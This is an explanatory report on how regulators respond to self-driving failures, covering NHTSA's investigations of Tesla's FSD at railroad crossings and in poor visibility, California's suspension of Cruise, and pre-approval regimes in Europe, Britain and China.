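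## What do US regulators do after a failure?

NHTSA does not approve driving software before release, so its main power is to investigate failures afterwards and have the manufacturer fix any defect. The process can take less than two months if the company agrees that something is wrong, but can also take years. NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's FSD since October 2024 for crashes in poor visibility, and since October 2025 for breaking traffic laws, including at railroad crossings. Neither investigation had led to a recall by early December 2026.

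### From a complaint to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for patterns in owners' complaints, news reports and the crash reports that companies file under the Standing General Order. Anyone can also petition it to investigate. On September 23, 2026, it received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, with links to three videos as evidence. On October 9, it opened a review covering about 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The law gives the agency 120 days to grant or deny a petition, so this decision is due by January 21, 2027, though the agency has often taken longer.

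If a pattern looks serious, the office opens a *preliminary evaluation*. Investigators send the company an *information request*, a numbered list of questions that it is legally required to answer. They then close the case or upgrade it to an *engineering analysis*, in which they study the design, examine more crashes and may test vehicles. NHTSA must complete this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). The agency's traditional targets are about four months for a preliminary evaluation and a year for an engineering analysis.

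If the investigators find a defect, they ask the company to recall the vehicles. A company that refuses can present its case at a public meeting. NHTSA can then order the recall, and the company can challenge the order in court. Disputes rarely get that far. A company can also start a recall at any time, and it must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect.

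A safety defect is one that creates an *unreasonable risk* of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. The law sets no numerical threshold, but a federal appeals court explained how to apply the term in two decisions against General Motors. In 1975 it held that a defect can exist if a significant number of vehicles fail in normal use, including misuse the manufacturer should expect. In 1977 it held that a sudden loss of steering can be an unreasonable risk even if it is likely to injure few people.

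Both decisions matter for FSD at railroad crossings. Failures there may be rare, but a collision with a train is often fatal. Tesla tells drivers to supervise the car at all times, but this warning does not rule out a defect. Research shows that people pay less attention as they get used to automated steering, so Tesla should expect some drivers to be distracted.

### What a recall means when the fix is software

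Calling a software update a recall has legal consequences, though Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has objected to the term. The company has to publicly describe the defect and explain how it discovered it, notify owners and provide the remedy for free. It cannot sell new cars that still have the defect, and NHTSA can investigate whether the remedy worked. Waymo's explanations of its construction-zone, school-bus and flooding failures are public because it filed recalls. If Tesla fixes a railroad-crossing fault in an ordinary update, the public may see only a vague line in the release notes.

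A software recall can also leave the problem partly unsolved. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD, partly because they could drive straight from turn-only lanes. NHTSA is now investigating reports of the same behaviour. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. Four months later, NHTSA began reviewing that remedy because crashes had continued.

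A later software update can bring back a fault that a recall fixed, or create a new one, whereas a replacement brake part stays in the car. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring each later version to pass tests for every failure that has led to a recall.

### The investigation of FSD's traffic violations

On September 29, 2025, thirteen days after NBC News published its investigation of FSD at railroad crossings, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA to ask for a formal investigation. Until then, the agency had said only that it knew of the incidents and was in contact with Tesla. The letter, which Markey's office published, also urged NHTSA to consider restricting FSD to the roads and weather it was designed for, and requiring Tesla to rename it.

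NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, eight days later. The agency attributes the investigation to complaints, crash reports and media reports. The senators' request may have influenced the decision to include crossings, but it probably did not cause the whole investigation, which is much broader.

The evaluation covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports describe cars running red lights or entering lanes for oncoming traffic. In six crashes, a Tesla using FSD ran a red light and collided with another vehicle. At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first stopped completely, as Joshua Brown's Tesla did at a Texas railroad crossing six months later.

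Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there, which should protect drivers in Joppa. But if Tesla changed only how its cars handle that intersection, the same fault could remain elsewhere.

NHTSA accepts that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for obeying traffic law. Its investigators are therefore examining whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver has no time to stop it. If it does, the system is defective even when the driver did everything right.

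NHTSA sent Tesla its questions on December 3, 2025. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The total is 80 reports, some of which describe more than one violation, although it was widely reported as 80 violations. The increase from 58 in two months is weak evidence that FSD was getting worse, because publicity about an investigation encourages owners to complain.

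NHTSA's definition of the alleged defect includes violations at railroad crossings, and Tesla must mark which incidents happened at one. For each crash, the company must provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. It must show what the software detected, what it planned to do, what information it gave the driver and how the driver responded. Almost all the crossing videos lack these data, which could show whether the software failed to detect the lights or detected them and the car drove on.

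NHTSA also asked how many miles Tesla's cars drive with FSD engaged, but not how many active crossings they encounter, so it cannot calculate a failure rate for crossings from those answers. Tesla could supply such a rate, if it has measured one, in response to another question, about how consistently FSD obeys each kind of traffic law.

Answers to NHTSA's eleven questions were originally due on January 19, 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline for ten of them, some more than once.

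| Information | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Numbers of complaints, crashes and legal claims | February 23 |
| Vehicle data and video for each incident | March 9 |
| Tesla's tests and design changes | April 13 |
| Detailed accounts of each crash | April 17 |

Tesla said the original response period included the Christmas holidays and overlapped with two other large NHTSA requests. A keyword search of its records had also produced many irrelevant results. In mid-January it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla expected to process only ten relevant incidents a week once it had identified them.

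These are plausible reasons for a delay, but they also suggest that Tesla had no ready list of FSD's traffic violations. A company that routinely counted failures at red lights and crossings could have answered much sooner.

In March, NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for information on tests and design changes and agreed to limit that information to FSD (Supervised), which leaves out the older Beta versions. On March 20, NHTSA granted the last extension, which allowed Tesla to submit its crash accounts in stages until April 17, more than four months after the original request. The public memos give the deadlines but not Tesla's answers.

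A company that fails to answer NHTSA can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. If NHTSA treated a missing answer as one continuing violation, the fine would be up to about $10 million a year, a small sum for a company of Tesla's size, and would take more than 13 years to reach the maximum. However, NHTSA could count several violations at once.

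As of early December 2026, almost 14 months after the case opened, it still appears to be a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA has announced no engineering analysis, recall or closure. The crossing failures in West Covina in March and Texas in April, and the one Lambert reported in August, all happened while the investigation was open.

### The investigation of FSD in poor visibility

The other investigation stemmed from a crash on November 28, 2023, in which a Tesla with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began work on a related software update the next day. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024, citing four crashes and covering about 2.4 million cars.

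NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the alleged defect as a failure to detect that the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver, which is narrower than an inability to drive in fog. Tesla introduced software for this purpose when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common problems such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact.

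A warning is of little use if it comes too late for the driver to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph (26.8 metres per second) towards a stopped vehicle. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, needs about 139 metres to stop. At 60 mph, the car would cover that distance in 5.2 seconds, so the warning has to come at least that long before the car would reach the stopped vehicle.

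Making the software more sensitive would produce earlier warnings but also more false alarms. Suppose glare hides the road for 10 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 90% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others would produce 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so drivers might learn to ignore it. If Tesla made the detector less sensitive, so that it caught 60% of those minutes and gave a false alarm in 0.1% of the others, it would produce 6 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, but it would miss 4 dangerous minutes instead of 1.

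NHTSA is examining this trade-off. It has asked Tesla for its counts of correct and false detections, and asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An alert without a chime annoys drivers less, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen may miss it.

NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation on March 18, 2026, after 17 months, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3,203,754 cars. The agency had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, and planned to analyse six more incidents. Tesla concluded from its analysis that its update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Even if that is right, the update would probably not have helped in the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

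Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine could be too low. The agency had already opened a separate audit of Tesla's crash reporting in August 2025. Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent that October. Late reporting matters because the defect process relies on crash reports to reveal patterns.

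As part of its engineering analysis, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 new questions on July 2, 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the tests, emails and meeting notes behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of cameras. Electrek (2026) links the request to Tesla's decision to remove radar. The document is not public, so it is unclear what Tesla's engineers concluded.

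NHTSA also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions." In another, a driver asked about texting while using FSD, and Musk replied "yes", depending on the surrounding traffic. Such statements affect what misuse Tesla should expect, because a driver who believes that FSD works in a snowstorm has less reason to take over when one begins.

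Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. NHTSA had not announced a recall or closed the case by early December.

If NHTSA finds a defect, the remedy could be software that detects glare sooner and slows the car while the driver takes over. Adding radar to 3.2 million cars would be far more expensive, and the agency has not proposed it. Better detection of poor visibility would also help at railroad crossings. In the Camden crash, the Tesla was traveling at about 60 mph in heavy fog when it reached a passing train.

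### Investigating a single crash

NHTSA uses defect investigations to look for faults shared by many cars. It can also send a special crash investigation team to examine one crash in detail, and the team's findings may support a defect case.

In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. NHTSA opened a special investigation, and so did the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by mid-July federal investigators had found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. This overrode Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026).

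This is strong evidence that the software did not cause the acceleration, though it does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. The driver may have mistaken it for the brake. The NTSB usually takes one to two years to publish a final report.

The Katy crash shows why a report that FSD was "engaged" is not enough reason to blame the software. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three other deaths listed in federal filings, with details hidden from the public. Pedal and steering data could show whether these crashes resemble the one in Katy or point to a software fault.

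The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the Department of Transportation. It investigates selected crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall, fine a company or take a car off the road. The Transportation Secretary must respond to its recommendations within 90 days but does not have to follow them.

Companies can ignore the NTSB's advice too. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that six carmakers restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. By early 2020, all but Tesla had responded.

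The NTSB's strength is that it can investigate causes outside the vehicle. Its school-bus investigation found that a remote worker had wrongly told a Waymo that the bus was not loading. A defect investigation limited to the car's software might have missed this. The NTSB also examines how regulators performed, which NHTSA cannot do impartially when its own rules are part of the problem.

### How California stopped Cruise

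California can act faster than NHTSA because robotaxi companies need the state's permission to operate there. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street on October 2, 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24.

The DMV gave two main reasons: it considered the cars unsafe for public roads, and it said Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The DMV said Cruise staff met with officials the day after the crash and showed them video that ended when the car first stopped, before it dragged the woman. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13.

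Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that the company hired later found that staff had tried to play it, but a poor internet connection had interfered. Staff had failed to mention the dragging, relying on the video to show it. Even on this more favourable account, the regulator left the meeting without learning about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash.

Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from crash reports. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

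The federal fines were small for Cruise, which had cost General Motors billions of dollars. Losing its permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers in its main market. A permit also gives a company a strong reason to be open with the regulator, which matters because the company holds most of the evidence after a crash.

A state's suspension takes effect before the company has had a full hearing, and a mistaken one could stop a service that is safer than human drivers. That risk was worth taking in the Cruise case, because the car had moved with a person trapped underneath it and the DMV could no longer rely on what the company told it. California's November 2026 order against Waymo was more limited, applying only to freeways.

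California could not have stopped the FSD failures at crossings by suspending a robotaxi permit, because a Tesla owner who supervises FSD needs only a driving licence.

### Is the federal process too slow?

The time regulators take varies from days to years.

| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo on freeways, California DMV | November 2026 incidents | Freeway ban | 6 days |
| Cruise, California DMV | Crash | Suspension | 22 days |
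| Waymo and school buses, NHTSA | Investigation opened | Recall filed | 54 days |
| Tesla Autopilot, NHTSA | Investigation opened | Recall filed | 28 months |
| FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA | Investigation opened | No recall by December 2026 | Over 25 months |
| FSD traffic violations, NHTSA | Investigation opened | No recall by December 2026 | Almost 14 months |

Waymo's school-bus recall was quick because the company found the cause itself and controlled every car. The Tesla cases are harder because they involve millions of privately owned cars, many software versions and drivers who share responsibility, so some of the extra time is unavoidable. Tesla also disagreed with NHTSA's analysis before the Autopilot recall, though it agreed to the recall without an order.

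The main advantage of the federal process is that it uses evidence from real roads. It can deal with faults that nobody thought to test for before release, and it does not delay software that makes driving safer. NHTSA can also act before anyone dies. It included railroad crossings in PE25012 when the known cases were near misses and minor crashes.

The disadvantage is that the public is exposed to the fault while NHTSA gathers evidence. At the earlier example's rate of 17.4 billion miles a year worldwide, FSD users would drive about 20 billion miles in 14 months. Tesla also keeps changing the software, so by the time investigators understand a crash, most owners may be using a version that has fixed the fault, made it worse or replaced it with another.

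Staffing is part of the problem. NHTSA had about 770 employees in spring 2025 and expected that number to fall to about 555 that year as people accepted offers to leave. The remaining investigators have to understand large neural networks and check thousands of records from a company that knows its system far better than they do. More engineers would help, but Tesla would still spend weeks searching its own files.

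Regular reports of how often cars fail to stop for flashing crossing lights would save more time, because NHTSA could begin an investigation with a failure rate instead of a collection of videos. NHTSA could also ask for a temporary safeguard during the investigation, such as having FSD tell drivers to take over before every crossing. This would annoy drivers, but the annoyance would be minor compared with a train collision, and Tesla could remove the safeguard once the data showed that the cars stopped reliably.

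## How do Europe, Britain and China approve self-driving vehicles?

In Europe, Britain and China, a company generally needs official approval before selling a self-driving vehicle or carrying passengers in one. Europe uses type approval, in which the manufacturer gives a national authority technical documents and sample vehicles. The authority examines and tests them, and its approval then covers every vehicle of that type. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, contrasts this with US self-certification, under which the regulator checks vehicles once they are in use. Europe also requires approval for driver assistance, so Tesla needed it before releasing FSD to customers there, unlike in the United States.

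### One robotaxi in four places

Suppose a company builds a Level 4 robotaxi for one city, and some of its routes cross a railway. In Texas, the company needs only its own certification, its statements to the state and the state's authorisation. No official has to watch the car approach a crossing. Europe, Britain and China all require more evidence first.

| Place | Who decides | What happens before the public can ride |
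|---|---|---|
| Texas | The state | The company submits statements and an emergency plan |
| European Union | A national approval authority, then the country where the car will run | The authority audits the company, reviews its evidence and runs its own tests |
| Britain, once its new law is fully in force | The Transport Secretary | The government authorises the vehicle and licenses its operator |
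| China | The city, for a robotaxi service | A test laboratory checks the car on a closed course, and the company then moves through supervised stages on the road |

### What the UN rules require

The rules that the UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 come as two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties.

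The EU, Britain and Japan belong to a 1958 agreement whose members generally accept each other's type approvals. A new UN regulation takes effect for every member except those that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet (United Nations, 2026). Regulation 185 is due to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

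The United States and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no shared approvals. Its members are expected to start adopting some or all of a global regulation into their own law. A country that decides it cannot must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 26 therefore does not yet bind US companies.

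Both texts have the same main requirements. The manufacturer needs a safety case and a safety management system, which is its procedure for finding and fixing hazards. It must also show that its tests are credible and monitor its vehicles after release. The system must drive no worse than a careful, competent person would, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. That is a higher standard than the average driver. But the rules don't set a single performance figure that a system must reach, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

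Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any collision its robotaxi has during testing. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show what it changed before it could get approval. The assessor would then choose confirmatory tests based on the car's operational design domain and the claims in its safety case. The tests could take place inside the domain, at its edge or outside it. After release, the manufacturer would report "critical occurrences" above set thresholds. These reports could reveal more than US crash reports do, but only if the thresholds cover events such as a car stopping on a railway and driving off before a train arrives.

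The UN working group postponed some subjects, including remote assistance. This is a serious gap, as the remote worker's mistake in Austin showed. An assessor could still examine remote assistance as part of the safety case, but would have no detailed requirements to apply.

### The EU's own rules for robotaxis

The EU already had rules for Level 4 vehicles in Regulation 2022/1426, which sets out how an authority approves the driving system of a fully automated vehicle (European Commission, 2022). The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area or between fixed points, and cars that park themselves. Approval covers the vehicle, but each country still decides where driverless services may run.

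The EU allows self-driving vehicles only in small series, which for passenger cars means 1,500 of each type a year. Waymo would need almost three years to put its present fleet of about 4,000 on European roads if all the cars were of one type. In the US, Zoox's exemption allows 2,500 vehicles a year, and there is no federal limit on the number of Waymo cars with steering wheels. In 2025 the European Commission promised to lift the EU limit for automated parking first and then extend the rules to more uses.

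A cap is a crude safeguard, but it limits how many people are exposed to a fault that the tests missed. It also makes a European robotaxi service harder to finance, because the company has to spread the cost of approval over fewer cars.

The regulation includes a minimum list of traffic scenarios, such as lane changes, turns across traffic, emergency manoeuvres and motorway toll stations. The authority uses those relevant to where the car will drive, so a company whose robotaxi stays on city streets does not have to show that it can pass a toll station.

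### How Tesla's FSD won approval in the Netherlands

FSD went through a different approval process because it is a Level 2 system. On April 10, 2026, RDW approved it under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026). The approval was provisional and valid only in the Netherlands. Other EU countries could accept it individually, according to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), which began its own assessment for Finnish conditions.

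RDW spent more than 18 months assessing Tesla's FSD Supervised. According to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026), the system was assessed against more than 400 separate requirements. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW says its staff carried out over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD to data from recent Teslas without it, and its own experts checked Tesla's statistics.

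This is much more outside scrutiny than FSD has had before any US release. Comparing recent Teslas with each other also avoids the vehicle-age problem in Tesla's US safety claims. But the test drivers may have been more attentive than ordinary owners, and RDW has not published the results by type of road. RDW says it cannot always release the commercially sensitive information that manufacturers give it. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW denied in June that Tesla had supplied misleading data, but outsiders cannot check the analysis.

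The test distance was also short for rare events. Suppose the cars crossed a railway once every 20 miles and found the lights flashing at one in 108 crossings, as in the earlier examples. They would have met flashing lights about 520 times in 1.8 million kilometres. Even with no failures, the rule of three would show only that FSD fails in fewer than about one in 170 encounters.

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD available and had no "relevant incidents," a term RDW does not define in its explanation. In late November, RDW said it still had not needed to intervene over such an incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). This record is encouraging about common kinds of crash but provides almost no evidence about railroad crossings, because at the average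 US rate, cars driving 24 million kilometres would have only about a 1% chance of colliding with a train.

RDW warns that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable. The videos from US crossings are therefore not direct evidence about the European software, and a clean record in the Netherlands does not show that the American software is safe.

The approved version of Tesla's FSD let drivers set it to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Germany, Sweden, France and the European Transport Safety Council objected, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Germany said it would support approval across the EU if Tesla cut the margin to 10% and changed the product's name. It believes that slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes help traffic flow, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*.

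Tesla asked for both changes, and RDW approved them on November 3 (Afonso 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts. The software's European name is Tesla Assisted Driving. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the highest setting falls from 75 km/h to 55. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared would then stop in about 23 metres instead of 43.

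Approval across the EU needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. According to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), the meeting that could decide the matter has moved from December 1 to December 15. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote on that date as possible but not certain. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has also said the system needs further safety-related changes first. Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch decision on their own.

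### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers approval, liability and investigation. It lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The government must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." British courts already use nearly the same phrase to decide whether a person has driven carelessly.

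The Act treats a vehicle as driving legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. At a level crossing, a car that ignores the flashing lights commits an offence even if the train is still far away. Regulators could therefore judge a car by how often it fails to stop, without waiting for collisions, though they would still have to decide what risk is acceptable.

Every authorised vehicle must have a company that answers for how it drives, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. The Act then distinguishes between two kinds of journey:

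- In a car that sometimes needs a human, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge." While the car drives itself, that person cannot be prosecuted for running a red light or speeding. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and become the driver again if they fail to take over in time after the car asks them to.
- In a robotaxi with no such person, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey and deal with breakdowns.

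Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car first pays the person hurt by the car and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The injured person does not have to prove that the software was defective.

The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or misstate important safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Britain can appoint inspectors to find the causes of an incident without assigning blame. It can also prosecute companies for marketing that might make people think an ordinary car drives itself.

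Most of this system is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government brought the first commercial pilots without a safety driver forward to spring 2026, and planned to put the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Waymo and the British developer Wayve both announced plans for London. The pilots rely on a separate permit for passenger services, which in most cases also needs the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority. In London that is Transport for London, which also runs the city's buses and Underground and so has a say over robotaxis that San Diego's transit agency lacks.

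### China's permits and standards

China approves automated driving in stages. Cities issue robotaxi permits first for tests with a safety operator on board, then for tests without one, and finally for paid rides. In November 2023, four ministries set up a national pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles that manufacturers want to sell.

China's industry ministry gave the first two Level 3 cars conditional approval in December 2025. Changan's car could drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and Arcfox's at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Companies chosen for the pilot would use the cars before private buyers could. These limits greatly reduce the number of unusual situations the software can encounter, since urban expressways, for instance, have no level crossings.

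China's most prominent failure involved a Level 2 car and killed three students. On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with its driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to Xiaomi, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, the driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h.

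The warning came two to four seconds before the impact, too late for a driver with ordinary reactions to stop. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 184 metres to stop from 116 km/h, a distance the car covers in 5.7 seconds at that speed.

The Chinese government responded within weeks. On April 16 the industry ministry called in about 60 car industry representatives and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do or to test unfinished features on customers. It also tightened control of software updates. In September it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, planned to take effect in 2027. NHTSA has no comparable standard for FSD.

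China already required approval of new car models before the Xiaomi crash. That approval did not prevent the crash, because no mandatory standard yet covered how this kind of driver assistance should handle a closed lane.

A second mandatory standard will cover Levels 3 and 4. By June 2026 it had been drafted and was awaiting approval, according to 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). It builds on the UN's global regulation and adds standardised test scenarios. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that, according to the ministry, the standard will also have more detailed technical requirements and stronger rules on training users. Standardised scenarios make it easier to compare companies than the UN's approach does, but a company can tune its software to pass them.

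### Do these rules test level crossings?

The rules cover police and roadworks more directly than railways. Under the UN guidance, a system should have "strategies to detect and respond to instructions from road safety agents," according to GlobalAutoRegs. These instructions include orders to pull over, move out of the way or not overtake. An order not to overtake would apply to the traffic break that a Waymo tried to pass on Interstate 280. The manufacturer may meet the requirement through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive the car.

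The EU regulation requires a system to detect and respond to roadworks, police and emergency vehicles, among other things. It does not appear to include a separate scenario for level crossings, which are covered by the general duty to obey traffic rules, as they are in the US bill.

Whether a robotaxi is tested at railroad crossings under the UN rules depends on its routes, its safety case and the assessor. Under the guidance, manufacturers should consider the environment, the driving skills involved, the type of scenario and the traffic rules when they show how much their tests cover. A careful assessor who found a railway on the robotaxi's map would ask for crossing tests under at least two of these headings, but a less careful one could approve the car without them.

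Britain's Act does not list scenarios and leaves the detail to the safety principles and later regulations. China's new standard could include a railroad crossing among its standard scenarios for Levels 3 and 4, but the ministry's June announcement did not name any of the scenarios.

Even a good European crossing test might not reveal software that confuses a crossing signal with the flashing red light at an ordinary US junction, because flashing red lights in Britain and most of Europe always mean that drivers must stop and wait.

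### Has approval in advance prevented failures?

There is no documented case of a foreign authority finding a crossing fault, in FSD or any other system, that US regulators had missed. The closest thing to a success is the speed margin, which European governments made Tesla reduce without waiting for a crash. To do the same, NHTSA would have to show that the margin amounted to a defect. But RDW's tests did not stop the 50% margin, which it approved in April. Other governments forced the reduction by withholding their votes, and because the margin was a visible setting, no testing was needed to find the problem.

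Approval can also catch faults introduced by software updates. When Tesla changed its European software in November, RDW assessed the changes before they reached customers and found no harmful side effects. Waymo's school-bus fault came with an update that no US regulator had to review, though a review might have caught it.

The main drawback of requiring approval in advance is delay. If a robotaxi fleet drives 4 million miles a week and each mile replaces one driven by a human, there would be about 12 fewer injury crashes a week, based on Waymo's figures. An 18-month delay would then mean roughly 970 injury crashes that the service could have prevented. Nobody has reliably shown whether FSD makes driving safer, so the effect of delaying it is unknown. The case for approval in advance is therefore stronger for a system without a good safety record than for one that has already driven hundreds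 of millions of miles elsewhere.

An authority could reduce the delay by accepting such a record as part of the evidence and focusing its own tests on situations the record covers poorly. It would test the imaginary robotaxi less on ordinary lane changes and more on flashing lights in low sun, queues beyond the tracks and local signals new to the car.
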